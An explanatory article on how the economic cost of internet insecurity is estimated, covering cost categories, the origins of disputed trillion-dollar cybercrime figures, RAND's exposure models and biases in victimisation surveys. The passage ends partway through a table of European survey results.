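# Measuring the economic cost of internet insecurity

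## What counts as a cost of internet insecurity?

The economic cost of internet insecurity is what people, firms and governments lose because criminals and hostile states can break into, disrupt or misuse networked computers, plus what everyone spends to prevent it. Economists, police forces and security companies have estimated the annual cost, with widely varying results. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, surveyed 27 estimates and found totals ranging from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. This thousandfold spread is too large to be ordinary measurement error. Poor data explains some of it, but much of it comes from differences in what estimators choose to count.

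The internet's basic protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data, came from a small community of researchers who mostly trusted one another. The 1982 standard for sending mail let a sender write any return address, and the early web carried passwords as readable text. Hundreds of millions of households and businesses then joined. Protections came later, mostly in response to abuse. An emergency response team was formed after a self-copying program clogged the network in 1988, encrypted web pages came once shops wanted to take card payments, and spam filters came once spam had become a nuisance to everybody. Deploy-first means releasing a technology widely and fixing its security as harms appear, as happened here.

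### One attack, four kinds of cost

A direct loss is money or goods that pass from victim to criminal. In a hypothetical ransomware attack, a gang gets into the network of a manufacturer with 300 staff, encrypts its files and demands payment for the key. If the firm pays $400,000, that payment is a direct loss.

The firm then hires investigators, replaces servers, pays lawyers and compensates customers whose details leaked. A regulator fines it $100,000 for handling those details carelessly. The total, including the fine, is $700,000. All of it is response cost, which is what a victim spends after an incident on investigation, repair, legal work and compensation.

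Meanwhile the production line stands idle for three weeks, and the firm misses orders that would have earned it $900,000. This is an indirect cost, a category that covers losses resulting from an incident or from the fear of one, such as lost business, lost trust and stolen know-how. The firm was also already paying $150,000 a year for backups, antivirus software and a part-time security officer. This is a defence cost, which is money spent in advance to prevent incidents. Other firms in the trade hear of the attack and raise their own security budgets, so their defence costs rise too.

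Several figures for the cost of the attack are correct, depending on what is counted. The direct loss alone was $400,000. Adding response costs brings the total to $1.1 million, adding indirect costs brings it to $2 million, and adding a year of the firm's own defence brings it to $2.15 million.

In practice, the categories overlap. Lukosiute and colleagues use the same four, but their table of definitions lists ransom payments under both direct and response costs. The table also lists idle staff time under indirect costs, while a later passage counts it as a response cost. Anyone who adds up figures from several studies has to check for items that are counted twice or left out.

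Indirect costs are the hardest to estimate. A company that discovers a theft of designs may not know for years what the thieves took or whether a competitor can use it. Lukosiute and colleagues exclude indirect costs because the available methods rely so heavily on judgement, but these costs make up most of some other estimates. In 2011 the defence contractor Detica estimated that cybercrime cost the United Kingdom £27 billion a year, and it attributed £21 billion of that to companies' losses from espionage and the theft of business secrets. Anderson, Barton and colleagues report in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) that the claim about companies' losses was widely disbelieved.

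Global figures differ in the same way. The antivirus company McAfee and the Washington think tank CSIS conceded in *Net Losses* (2014) that the choice of what to include affects the size of any estimate. They included nearly everything, even damaged reputations. Their three results were $375 billion, $445 billion and $575 billion, according to the UK Home Office's review *Understanding the costs of cyber crime*. The review also covers a much narrower consumer survey by Symantec, another antivirus maker. The record kept by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is narrower still, because it relies on victims to come forward. Its total for 2025 was $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

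| Estimate | Annual amount | Whose losses | Costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3 total for 2025, from Help Net Security | $20.9 billion | People and firms who complained, mostly American | Chiefly direct |
| Symantec, 2013 | $113 billion | Consumers in 24 countries | Direct |
| McAfee and CSIS, 2014 | $375–575 billion | The world | Direct, response, defence, indirect |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, 2026 | About $500 billion | The world | Direct, response, defence |

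The two largest figures are close, but neither is evidence for the other, because they are twelve years apart and one includes a category of cost that the other omits.

### Hacking, fraud and the question of cause

An estimate depends as much on which crimes it includes as on which costs. Cyber-dependent crime is crime against computers, networks or data, such as hacking and ransomware. Cyber-enabled crime (some sources say "cyber-assisted") is an older kind of crime, chiefly fraud, committed through computers and networks. Cybercrime as a whole has no agreed definition. Congress passed the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act because reliable data were lacking, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America*. The act required the FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics to add cybercrime to their regular statistics, and it started the National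 Academies' work on a taxonomy. Lukosiute and colleagues take their division between the two kinds of crime from that taxonomy.

The FBI's total for reported losses depends heavily on whether fraud is counted. Cyber-enabled fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85%, of the losses that victims reported for 2025, according to Help Net Security. Without fraud, roughly $3.2 billion remains. Investment scams alone led to 72,984 complaints and $8.6 billion in losses, according to IC3 (2026), or about $118,000 per complaint. Ransomware led to 3,611 complaints and $32.3 million in losses, the latter figure from CyberScoop. That is about $9,000 per complaint and less than 0.2% of total reported losses.

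Ransomware looks trivial in these numbers partly because, as Lukosiute and colleagues point out, IC3 leaves the cost of repair out of its ransomware losses. A firm that refuses to pay the ransom and spends a million dollars rebuilding its systems may add nothing to the FBI's total. The cost of fraud is very largely direct loss, while much of the cost of hacking is in response, defence and indirect costs, so counting only direct losses makes fraud look like nearly the whole problem.

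Fraud obviously belongs in an estimate of what online crime costs, but an estimate of what insecurity costs should include only the frauds that would have failed on a secure internet, and it is much harder to find out which those are.

Some online crime would plainly have happened without the internet. When Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2012, the British government was about to move all welfare claims online. Welfare fraud was running at 0.8% of a £152 billion budget, or a little over £1.2 billion a year. Under a loose definition, all of it would count as cybercrime once claims moved online, even if the amount stolen stayed the same. In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the same research group reported that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, now took place online, and described crime over the previous decade as "merely moving online" rather than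 falling. If that is right, the losses recorded online are larger than the increase in crime that the internet caused.

A thief who shops with card numbers from a hacked retailer is at the other end. One firm's weak security directly causes losses elsewhere, and a total that excluded all fraud would miss them. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that a substantial portion of fraud depends on data from breaches, which is partly why they include fraud in their estimate. The claim is reasonable but thinly supported, since they give no percentage and the source they cite is an explanatory page by IBM. They also name an exception, "pig butchering", which requires no stolen data or broken software because the scammer befriends a stranger over weeks and coaxes him into a bogus investment.

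Business email compromise, which cost American victims about $3 billion in 2025, is a borderline case. A criminal poses as a director or a supplier and has a payment sent to the wrong account. He may have hijacked a real mailbox or only registered an address that looks right. Security failures explain losses from hijacked mailboxes better than losses from lookalike addresses.

NIST, the American standards agency, has published an argument against estimates that treat the cost of petty theft or car crashes as a ceiling for the cost of cybercrime. A burglar has to be physically present, which limits how much he can take, while anyone in the world can try to reach an online victim. This is a good argument against the ceiling, and it also counts against the idea that old crimes have simply moved online. But much of the harm it describes comes from connection rather than insecurity, since a perfectly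 secure messaging system would still deliver a stranger's lies. An estimate used to judge the practice of deploying systems before securing them should therefore count some fraud but not all of it, and it is more useful if it reports fraud separately from other cybercrime.

### When the thief gains what the victim loses

The manufacturer's $400,000 ransom is what economists call a transfer, because the gang gained what the manufacturer lost. The investigators' hours and the replacement servers are a resource cost, because the attack used up labour and equipment that would otherwise have gone to something else. The Home Office framework values such resources at their opportunity cost, meaning what they would have been worth in their best alternative use. It leaves out fines and insurance payouts, because a fine only moves money from a firm to the state and a payout only moves it from an insurer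 to a claimant. It includes what insurers spend on wages and offices to handle claims.

Applied strictly, this removes the ransom and the $100,000 fine from the manufacturer's bill. If rivals picked up two-thirds of the missed orders and earned the same profit on them, $600,000 of the $900,000 in lost profit went to them instead. That leaves $600,000 of response cost, $300,000 of profit that nobody earned and $150,000 of defence. Society is $1.05 million worse off, about half of what the firm would enter in its own accounts.

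The Home Office does not go quite that far, since it lists money lost among the consequences of crime. There are decent reasons to count stolen money as a cost. If the thieves are abroad, the money leaves the country. Most people would also refuse to count a criminal's gain as a benefit to society. And stealing consumes resources such as labour, but the amount stolen measures neither that labour nor the suffering of people forced to do it. Lukosiute and colleagues cite United Nations estimates that around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be working under coercion in online scam operations.

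Criminals' earnings can be close to what their crimes cost society, or far lower. The criminologist Michael Levi notes that where production and distribution are cheap, as with counterfeit medicines, criminals' profits roughly match the direct losses to society. The spam that advertised such medicines earned criminals much less than it cost society. They sent much of it through botnets, networks of infected computers that they control remotely. According to Anderson and colleagues, the botnet behind a third of the spam of 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars on spam prevention. That billion paid for stopping everyone's spam, but a third of it would still be more than a hundred times what the botnet earned.

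The gap exists because the botnet's owners did not pay for the computers or the filters. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. Externalities are common in internet security, and many result from decisions by people who mean no harm. A household that ignores updates may never notice that its computer is sending spam to strangers. A software company that ships early gets the sales, while its customers bear most of the losses from the bugs. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that a botnet operator made at most 50 cents a year from each infected machine. They reckon the machine's owner might have to spend hundreds of dollars cleaning it up.

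### The arithmetic of a total

Most attempts at a total come down to one sum, which Lukosiute and colleagues set out as a framework for comparing methods:

Total = Σ (Nᵢ × rᵢ × Lᵢ)

For each type of crime *i*, N is the number of people or firms who could fall victim, r is the share of them who fall victim in a year, and L is the average loss. The sign Σ means adding up the product of these three for all types of crime.

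The most common internet crime is not necessarily the one that costs the most. In a survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, which Lukosiute and colleagues reuse, 1.08% of respondents had lost money to bank or card fraud within a year, and their average loss was $3,546. That comes to $38.37 per adult, or about $10 billion for 260 million American adults. Goods that never arrived were a more common complaint, at 3.2%, but the average loss was only $117, so the national cost was just under $1 billion.

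The formula leaves out defence spending, since firms buy protection whether or not anyone attacks them. It also leaves out business lost because people fear fraud. Estimators have to add these costs separately, and many do not.

Each of the main disputes over cybercrime totals concerns a particular part of the calculation. Disputes about which crimes belong in Σ include whether to count fraud, and the complaint that a study of cryptocurrency payments misses whatever criminals collect by other means. N, the number of potential victims, is easy to find for one country from a census or a business register, but extrapolating from Britain or America to the whole world is mostly guesswork scaled by national income. Under-reporting affects r, the rate of victimisation, because complaint centres hear from only a fraction of victims, and estimators raise their figures to compensate. Some of the trillion-dollar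 figures omit r because they estimate exposure, meaning what could be lost if attacks succeeded. L, the average loss, is overstated when victims report a loss before the bank recovers the money, or when a database holds only the incidents bad enough to make the news. AI could raise any of these three terms, as Lukosiute and colleagues observe, or add new crimes to the list.

L is hard to estimate even when firms remember and report their losses accurately, because losses from cybercrime are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total. In a 2014 Oxford Economics survey of British firms, summarised by the Home Office, the average cost of cleaning up after attacks over two years was £0.8 million, while the median, the cost to the firm in the middle of the ranking, was £0.18 million. The survey received only 427 replies to almost 10,000 questionnaires, so it cannot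 be taken to represent British business as a whole, but a wide gap between average and median is expected when a few firms bear most of the losses. If nine firms lose £10,000 each and a tenth loses £5 million, the average loss is £509,000, far from what any of them lost, and a researcher who interviews only the first nine will estimate it at £10,000.

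## Where do the trillion-dollar figures come from?

The first famous trillion-dollar figure came from a single survey average. In 2008 McAfee commissioned a report on data theft, for which a marketing company surveyed about 1,000 technology executives around the world. Their firms had lost an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property that year, such as designs, formulas and business plans, for a total of $4.6 billion. McAfee released the report at Davos in January 2009 with a news release announcing that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion, a figure that did not appear in the report.

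Sal Viveros, the public relations official in charge of McAfee's report, told ProPublica that a group of technology, marketing and sales staff had got from billions to a trillion dollars by multiplying the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries studied (Maass and Rajagopalan, 2012). At an average loss of $4.6 million, it takes about 217,000 such companies to reach a trillion dollars. The losses that executives reported make up less than half a percent of that total. The rest assumes that about 217,000 other firms resemble the surveyed firms, which kept an average of $12 million worth of sensitive information on computers abroad.

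Researchers at Purdue University analysed the survey for McAfee. One of them, Jackie Rees Ulmer, saw a draft of the news release a few days early and objected to the number, though Viveros maintains that Purdue never told the company the data could not support it. In May 2009 President Obama used the figure in his first major speech on cybersecurity, and his administration's policy review cited the news release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who oversaw the review, told Maass and Rajagopalan that she had trusted the number because it seemed to come from Purdue. She had since largely stopped using it. General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, still used it in July 2012 when he urged Congress to pass new legislation.

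### Scaling up national guesses

McAfee then sponsored better work, an economic model from CSIS, and the totals came down. CSIS (2013) put American losses at $100 billion a year. In 2014, McAfee and CSIS estimated world losses by extrapolating in three ways from figures for 51 countries that account for 80% of world income. Applying the losses of high-income countries to the whole world gave $575 billion. Scaling up the total for every country with public data gave $375 billion, and working region by region gave $445 billion. They called none of these approaches satisfactory.

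National estimates put losses at 1.6% of GDP in Germany and 0.02% in Japan, an eightyfold difference between two rich manufacturing economies. McAfee and CSIS thought differences in national accounting explained such gaps better than differences in crime. For the European Union, they found one estimate of $16 billion and another of nearly $1 trillion. A total built from such data might have the right order of magnitude, but it is too imprecise to detect a 10% rise in losses over the next few years.

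Later editions nevertheless seem to show costs rising. *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Gross, 2018), an article for the Internet Society, described a rise from $500 billion in 2014 to $600 billion. McAfee, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybercrime Cost Is Almost 1% of Global GDP and Growing* (2018), said the range had moved from $345–445 billion to $445–600 billion. But the 2014 report gave a range of $375–575 billion, so the upper end rose by 4%, not the 35% implied by the restated range. In 2020 the next report in the series, *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, put the cost at $945 billion, or just over 1% of world GDP. This was close to McAfee's original estimate of $1 trillion, but outsiders could now at least discuss the method.

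### Putting a price on stolen secrets

Intellectual property is both the most important loss and the hardest to estimate, according to McAfee and CSIS. A thief who copies a design leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Eugene Spafford, who headed the Purdue centre that worked on McAfee's survey, pointed out in Communications of the ACM that even when the owner discovers a theft, its cost may become apparent only when the secrets turn up in a competitor's product.

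Suppose a firm spends $50 million developing a valve from which it expects $200 million in profit, and a hacker copies the drawings. If the thief never manufactures the valve, the firm loses little beyond the cost of cleaning up. If a rival uses the drawings to take half the sales, the firm loses $100 million in expected profit. The $50 million development cost is the easiest number to look up, but it measures neither loss. Estimates that count the full value of everything copied are too high when thieves fail to use what they took. Estimates that count only discovered thefts also miss some of the worst cases.

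Detica, the defence contractor behind the £27 billion estimate for the United Kingdom, attempted this valuation for all of British industry. *The Cost of Cyber Crime*, its report with the Cabinet Office, puts stolen intellectual property at £9.2 billion. Industrial espionage adds £7.6 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Cyber crime costs £27bn*. Together they come to £16.8 billion, or 62% of the national total. The rest of the £21 billion business share covers extortion and other crimes.

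*Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes how Detica estimated the cost of cybercrime to Britain. Detica measured each sector's value to the economy, judged how lucrative and feasible theft would be there, and assigned a probability of theft. It did not publish the probabilities or its reasons for choosing them, so readers cannot tell whether they are too high. If they were ten times too high, the estimate would fall from £27 billion to about £12 billion.

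Detica asked readers to treat its results as an illustrative guide, not as accurate or robust estimates. But in the UK government (2011) press release, its managing director said the report estimated "the real cost of cyber crime" for the first time. The security expert Peter Sommer told Information Age that it was nonsense to pretend the figures were reliable. In the same week Symantec, which had as much to gain from alarm as Detica, published a British figure less than a tenth as large, according to ITPro's *Does cyber crime really cost £27 billion a year?*.

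General Alexander also told his audience in 2012 that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, a figure he credited to Symantec. Unlike Detica's number, this one has no known author. When Maass and Rajagopalan tried to trace it, they found that Symantec had cited a legal paper that does not contain the figure. A Symantec researcher said he had meant another paper, which cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it had not developed the number and referred Maass and Rajagopalan to a Justice Department document, which credited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, which credited the FBI.

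### How a forecast became an annual loss

The largest commonly cited figures come from Cybersecurity Ventures, the company that publishes *Cybercrime Magazine*. It put the world's losses at $3 trillion for 2015 and predicted $6 trillion for 2021 and $10.5 trillion for 2025. Its list of costs includes stolen intellectual property, but the series did not start from an estimate of what that property, or anything else criminals had taken, was worth.

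In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*, Gary Warner (2021), an academic who writes about cybercrime, traces the $3 trillion figure to its origin. He reports that Cybersecurity Ventures relied on a Microsoft blog post from January 2016, whose author wrote that the World Economic Forum estimated the economic cost of cybercrime at $3 trillion. In fact, the Forum and the consultancy McKinsey had estimated in 2014 that cloud computing, big data and similar technologies might create $9.6–21.6 trillion in value. They warned that if attackers outpaced defenders, new regulations and corporate policies could slow innovation, at a cost to the world of around $3 trillion.

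That figure was the total future growth the world might forgo in the years up to 2020 if attackers gained the upper hand, an average of about $500 billion a year. One could defend counting it as an indirect cost, since the loss would result from the fear of attacks, but it would not be what cybercrime cost in 2015.

According to Warner, Cybersecurity Ventures explained the increase from $3 trillion to $6 trillion by pointing to growth in the number of internet users, from 2 billion in 2015 to a predicted 6 billion in 2022. Getting from $6 trillion to $10.5 trillion in four years takes growth of 15% a year. The company's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) describes the total as one that it has been "compounding upward" from the earlier figures.

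*Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025), the company's annual report, lowered the assumed growth rate from 15% to 2.5% a year from 2025 on, partly because "there is only so much money to steal". At the old rate, the figure for 2031 would have been about $24 trillion, twice as high. The company's founder, Steve Morgan, lists thirteen kinds of cost that the total includes, from stolen money to reputational harm, but gives no amount for any of them. Some overlap, since embezzlement and fraud are both ways of stealing money.

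Warner found a figure for only one component, ransomware, which Cybersecurity Ventures had separately predicted would cost $20 billion in 2021. That is a third of one percent of its $6 trillion total. He takes ransomware to be the largest source of damage and asks what the other 99.7% could be. His comparison leaves $5.98 trillion unaccounted for, but it does not quite refute the total, because the company had only called ransomware a top concern, and fraud takes far more money than ransomware from the victims who report to the FBI.

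### What could be lost and what is lost

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, produced an even higher number in 2018 using a much more transparent method. Its researchers built a spreadsheet that identifies the value at risk in each country and industry and lets users change the assumptions (Dreyer 2018, *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator*). They ran it with several sets of parameters and also tried a separate method.

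For each sector of the economy, Models 1 and 2 multiply the value of intellectual property, capital and income by the fraction exposed to cyberattack, then by the fraction of exposed value that an attack would destroy or steal. This gives the direct cost. The models then add losses that spread to other sectors, as when a car plant stops because its supplier has stopped. Model 3 calculates the fraction of revenue that each victim lost in recorded incidents and applies those fractions to the output of whole sectors.

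| RAND model | What it treats as exposed | Main data | Direct cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The share of assets that firms considered vulnerable | About 50 Dutch companies | $275 billion | $799 billion |
| 2 | All assets | Accounts of 4,447 listed companies | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| 3 | The revenue of every firm in a sector | About 900 incidents, 2005–2015 | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

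Models 1 and 2 don't include the probability of an attack, as Lukosiute and colleagues point out. If an industry has $1 trillion in assets, hackers can reach 20% of them, and a successful attack destroys a tenth of what it reaches, the exposure is $20 billion. If one firm in fifty suffers such an attack each year, and the firms are of similar size, the expected annual loss is $400 million. RAND's calculation stops at the $20 billion. Model 2 also treats every asset as vulnerable, which RAND conceded would include a cornfield. Model 3 in effect assumes that every firm in a sector is attacked and loses as large a share of its revenue as the victims in the database, whose losses were unusual enough for someone to record them.

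Deloitte, whose Dutch data went into model 1, had reported exposure and loss separately. *Cyber Value at Risk in the Netherlands* puts the expected loss at about €10 billion a year, or 1.5% of Dutch GDP, and gives the value at risk in a bad case as a separate and potentially much higher number. RAND's total for model 1 is 1.1% of world GDP, which is close to Deloitte's expected loss as a share of Dutch GDP. This makes model 1 look more reasonable than the other two, but the agreement is weak evidence because both calculations use data on the same Dutch companies.

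RAND's own wording helped readers mistake exposure for loss. The abstract refers to value at risk but then calls the results "the global cost of cyber crime". Bruce Schneier, a security writer who had advised the project, reprinted the abstract. His *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity* (2018) called the study the best attempt he had seen but warned that its results varied widely. Anyone who copied the top of the range, $22.5 trillion, from the abstract would have had little reason to suspect that it was not a loss. Lukosiute and colleagues have very low confidence in any of the three models as a measure of actual losses, though they note that RAND never aimed to measure those.

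### Checking the totals against the economy

RAND calculated that $22.5 trillion was 32.4% of world GDP. Lukosiute and colleagues put it at about 22% of the larger world economy of recent years. Losses that large would be impossible to overlook, even if victims did not report them.

Cybersecurity Ventures' figure of $10.5 trillion for 2025 is around 9% of world output, since American GDP was about $30 trillion and the world economy is 3.8 times as large. That is nearly $1,300 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, including infants and people who have never been online. If losses are proportional to national income, the American share is about $2.8 trillion, or more than $8,000 per resident. In the survey of American adults described earlier, bank and card fraud cost $38 per adult. Businesses bear many other losses, but they would have to be enormous to close that gap.

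The software industry's revenue is very roughly $1 trillion a year, so a $10 trillion annual loss from insecurity would be about ten dollars for every dollar spent on software. People losing that much would presumably buy less software or spend far more on protecting it. Such a loss is not strictly impossible, because software is worth more to its users than they pay for it. But Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that the world spends about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, which is only 2% of the supposed loss. Firms do underspend on security when others bear part of the damage, but underspending on this scale would be hard to explain, since much of the supposed damage falls on the firms themselves.

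The base figure, a loss of $3 trillion in 2015, also seems too high. In 2014 McAfee and CSIS cited studies that estimated the whole internet economy at $2–3 trillion a year, so the loss would have equalled or exceeded those estimates.

### How much can hidden losses explain?

People who produce high estimates reply, correctly, that victims hide their losses and that indirect costs are real. When hackers broke into Google in 2010, 34 other large companies also lost intellectual property, according to McAfee and CSIS, and only one of them came forward. Australia's computer emergency team found that 44% of victim companies reported attacks.

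A reporting rate of 44% would justify multiplying recorded losses by 2.3, but the American share of $10.5 trillion is more than 130 times the $20.9 billion that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. Even if victims reported only a tenth of what criminals took from them, direct losses would be $209 billion. Response, defence and indirect costs would have to account for the remaining $2.5 trillion, or about twelve dollars for every dollar stolen. Some crimes have ratios like that, and spam had a much higher one, but nobody has shown that cybercrime as a whole does.

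The best support for a high total comes from an economist at NIST, who had no security products to sell. He used a 2005 government survey of American businesses to estimate losses at between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP. If the whole world lost the same share today, the total would be between $1 trillion and $4.7 trillion, and even the top of that range is less than half of $10.5 trillion. The survey is old, and only 8,079 of the 36,000 businesses replied, so the range deserves little confidence. But it means a total above $1 trillion cannot be dismissed as absurd, particularly since the GovAI estimate of about $500 billion leaves out indirect costs.

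Hidden losses are therefore a reasonable defence of the later McAfee and CSIS totals, which start from estimates of actual losses, however poor. They are a much weaker defence of the Cybersecurity Ventures prediction of $10.5 trillion. Under-reporting is a reason to raise a count of losses, but the prediction's $3 trillion base was never such a count, so the prediction would match the true figure only by luck.

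### Who repeats the figures

Security companies gain when their customers are frightened. Detica acknowledged that it had an interest in defending organisations against attack, and Secure Anchor, a cybersecurity consultancy, sponsored the 2025 report from Cybersecurity Ventures. Secure Anchor's founder, Eric Cole, told Braue that calling cybercrime a trillion-dollar problem "wakes people up". But commercial interest does not reliably predict the size of an estimate. RAND had no product to sell and produced the highest figure, while McAfee paid for the research that halved its own trillion-dollar estimate. Commercial interest probably has more influence on which numbers people repeat than on how large the estimates are.

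Cybersecurity Ventures' numbers are still repeated. In August 2026 the company restated its $10.5 trillion figure to introduce statistics compiled by SWIF, which sells IT management and security. UpGuard, another security vendor, credits the World Economic Forum with the claim that cybercrime is the world's third-largest economy, and says criminals share a sum more than 50 times Microsoft's annual revenue. UpGuard is treating the whole cost of cybercrime, including victims' legal bills, as criminals' income.

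Organisations outside the security industry also repeat these figures. The Open University's *The Economic and Societal Impact of Cybercrime*, a course page still online in 2026, compares the $10.5 trillion figure with $232 billion a year for natural disasters. Another page from the same course, *Global Cybercrime Damage Costs*, uses the older $6 trillion figure and breaks it down to $16.4 billion a day.

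## Why are surveys and complaint counts hard to turn into totals?

A sounder total would start from what victims actually lost. In a victimisation survey, researchers ask a sample of people or firms whether they were victims and what they lost, then scale the answers up to the whole population. A complaint count is the sum of the losses that victims report to the authorities, which researchers scale up to allow for victims who never report. Both methods multiply limited evidence by a large number, which also magnifies small errors in that evidence.

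### How one answer can add a billion dollars

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined the surveys behind the loss figures of the day and concluded that nobody should place any faith in them. The two Microsoft researchers began with the calculation that turns survey answers into a total:

Estimate = (X ÷ R) × Σ f(rᵢ)

Surveys estimate a national loss by multiplying the losses respondents report, which may differ from their true losses, by the ratio of the population to the number of respondents. In a country of 200 million people, a survey with 1,000 respondents turns each reported dollar into $200,000, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Even with 5,000 respondents, each reported dollar still becomes $40,000, and a single false claim of $25,000 adds $1 billion.

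Election polls use samples similar in size to those of cybercrime surveys and usually work, because each respondent has one vote and mistakes in one direction tend to cancel mistakes in the other. But most people who answer a cybercrime survey have no loss to report. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached 4,917 people for its 2006 survey of identity theft. Only about 39 of them had suffered the kind in which a thief opens new accounts in the victim's name, so the sample for estimating the average loss from that crime was about 39 people.

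When victims are rare, differences in who agrees to take part also distort the results more. If victims are five times as likely as other people to respond, the survey will find roughly five times too many of them. Florêncio and Herley suspected this kind of bias in a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner on phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into handing over passwords. The survey's victimisation rate was ten times as high as estimates made without surveys. Some respondents also make things up. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% are habitual liars, up to half the reported cases could be false.

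Researchers can seldom check what survey respondents tell them. The FTC did examine the outliers in its 2006 identity theft survey, and it discarded two respondents, one of whom seems to have claimed $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of $15.6 billion, bringing it to about $53 billion, in line with the FTC's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. The apparent collapse in identity theft in 2006 and its later recovery may therefore be due more to careful editing of the data than to any change in crime.

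Errors in reported losses don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss. Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. Florêncio and Herley compare this with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must be equal. The gap all but disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners, so a small number of men with very large claims must account for most of it. If a man who has had 50 partners claims 100, 16 men with the median number would have to halve their own answers to cancel his exaggeration.

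The usual margin of error doesn't account for these problems, because it covers only chance variation in who is sampled. Florêncio and Herley's slides describe an imaginary survey of 5,000 people about their gambling winnings. The true national total is $23 million a week, but one respondent's false claim to have won $1 million adds $46 billion to the estimate, even though the survey's margin of error is 0.27%.

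### When the biggest victims are missing

A survey in which everybody tells the truth tends to underestimate total losses, because losses are so unequal that most samples contain too few of the people who lost the most.

Economists often describe quantities like this with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of victims who lose more than a given amount falls as a power of that amount. Suppose every victim loses at least $100 and the exponent is 1.2:

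Share of victims who lose more than x = (100 ÷ x)^1.2

The worst-hit fraction P of victims then bears a share P^(1/6) of all losses, so the top 1% bears 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%. The median victim loses $178, while the average loss is $600. Each victim in the top 1% loses more than about $4,600, and their average loss is about $28,000.

Suppose a survey finds 50 victims. The chance that none of them is in the top 1% by size of loss is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Surveys that miss the top 1% will typically put the average loss at around $325, a little over half the true figure. Another 31% of surveys will include exactly one victim from the top 1%. Even then, the average will usually exceed $600 only if that person lost more than about $14,000, and only about a quarter of the top 1% lost that much.

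More than four in five honest surveys of this size will come out too low. Some of the rest will be far too high because the sample happened to include a victim with an enormous loss. The average of thousands of such surveys would be about right, but a government normally commissions only one.

The exponent of 1.2 is an assumption, and real losses may well be more unequal. In this example, the average is 3.4 times the median. According to Florêncio and Herley, the ratio was 3.75 in the FTC's 2006 survey, 4.5 in Gartner's phishing survey and 9.7 among complaints to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, around the same time. They recommend discarding any estimate without a median or other measure of concentration. Many surveys of the time published only the average or the total.

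Without bank statements or court records, researchers also often can't tell whether someone who reports a very large loss, such as $900,000, is lying. They risk leaving out a large part of the losses if they delete the answer, but if they keep it and it is false, it can outweigh all the other answers in the survey.

### What better design can fix

People who study wealth face a similar problem, and they deal with it by interviewing additional rich households. The American Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed 3,824 households chosen with equal probability and another 438 from two much wealthier groups, with median wealth of $50 million and $300 million. Cybercrime researchers cannot easily copy this because nobody has a list of people who are likely to have lost large sums to fraud. It is more practical for surveys of businesses, since large firms are easy to find. Making the survey bigger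 instead gets expensive. A Justice Department survey of 56,480 people measured card fraud, and Florêncio and Herley calculated that measuring phishing as precisely would take more than a million respondents.

Adam Shostack, who had criticised security surveys in a book, defended a few of them in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He distinguished surveys of what people know, such as their budget, from surveys of what they think, and argued that both could be useful. The distinction matters for losses because a victim may know how much money left her account but can only guess how much the thief made. Some surveys nevertheless based their totals on the thief's gain. In the FTC's 2006 survey, the median answer for what the thief obtained was $500, while the median for what the victim lost was zero.

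Shostack's defence was only partial. He doubted that the average number of security staff at several large companies would be much use to anyone, even if every answer was correct. He advised readers to ask any new survey's author for the section explaining how it overcame the problems that Florêncio and Herley had described. One of the two replied beneath the post that "surveys done right are a great tool". *Sizing cybercrime* (2016) quotes Ross Anderson, who led the Cambridge group's work on the costs of cybercrime, as saying "Stop wasting money on measuring cybercrime" and recommending that the money go to the police.

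*Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (Riek, Böhme and colleagues, 2016), a later European survey, came close to supplying the section Shostack wanted. The researchers dialled random telephone numbers and interviewed 6,394 adult internet users in Germany, Estonia, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom about seven crimes over the previous five years. Because victims are rare, they recruited 256 extra, for a total of 1,242, and gave the extra victims less weight so that the results would not overstate how common crime was.

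They also asked whether the victim had lost any money, then how much, and then how much of the loss remained after any compensation from a bank or shop. They recorded lost time separately. About 91% of victims had lost time on their worst incident, but only 62% had lost money. An average that covered only the people who lost money would therefore have to be scaled down to apply to all victims.

| Crime | Victims who lost money | Average loss among them | Median loss among them |
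|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an online bank account | 33% | €2,106 | €630 |
| Scams | 45% | €1,078 | €176 |
| Online shopping fraud | 91% | €174 | €50 |
| Extortion | 13% | €197 | €131 |

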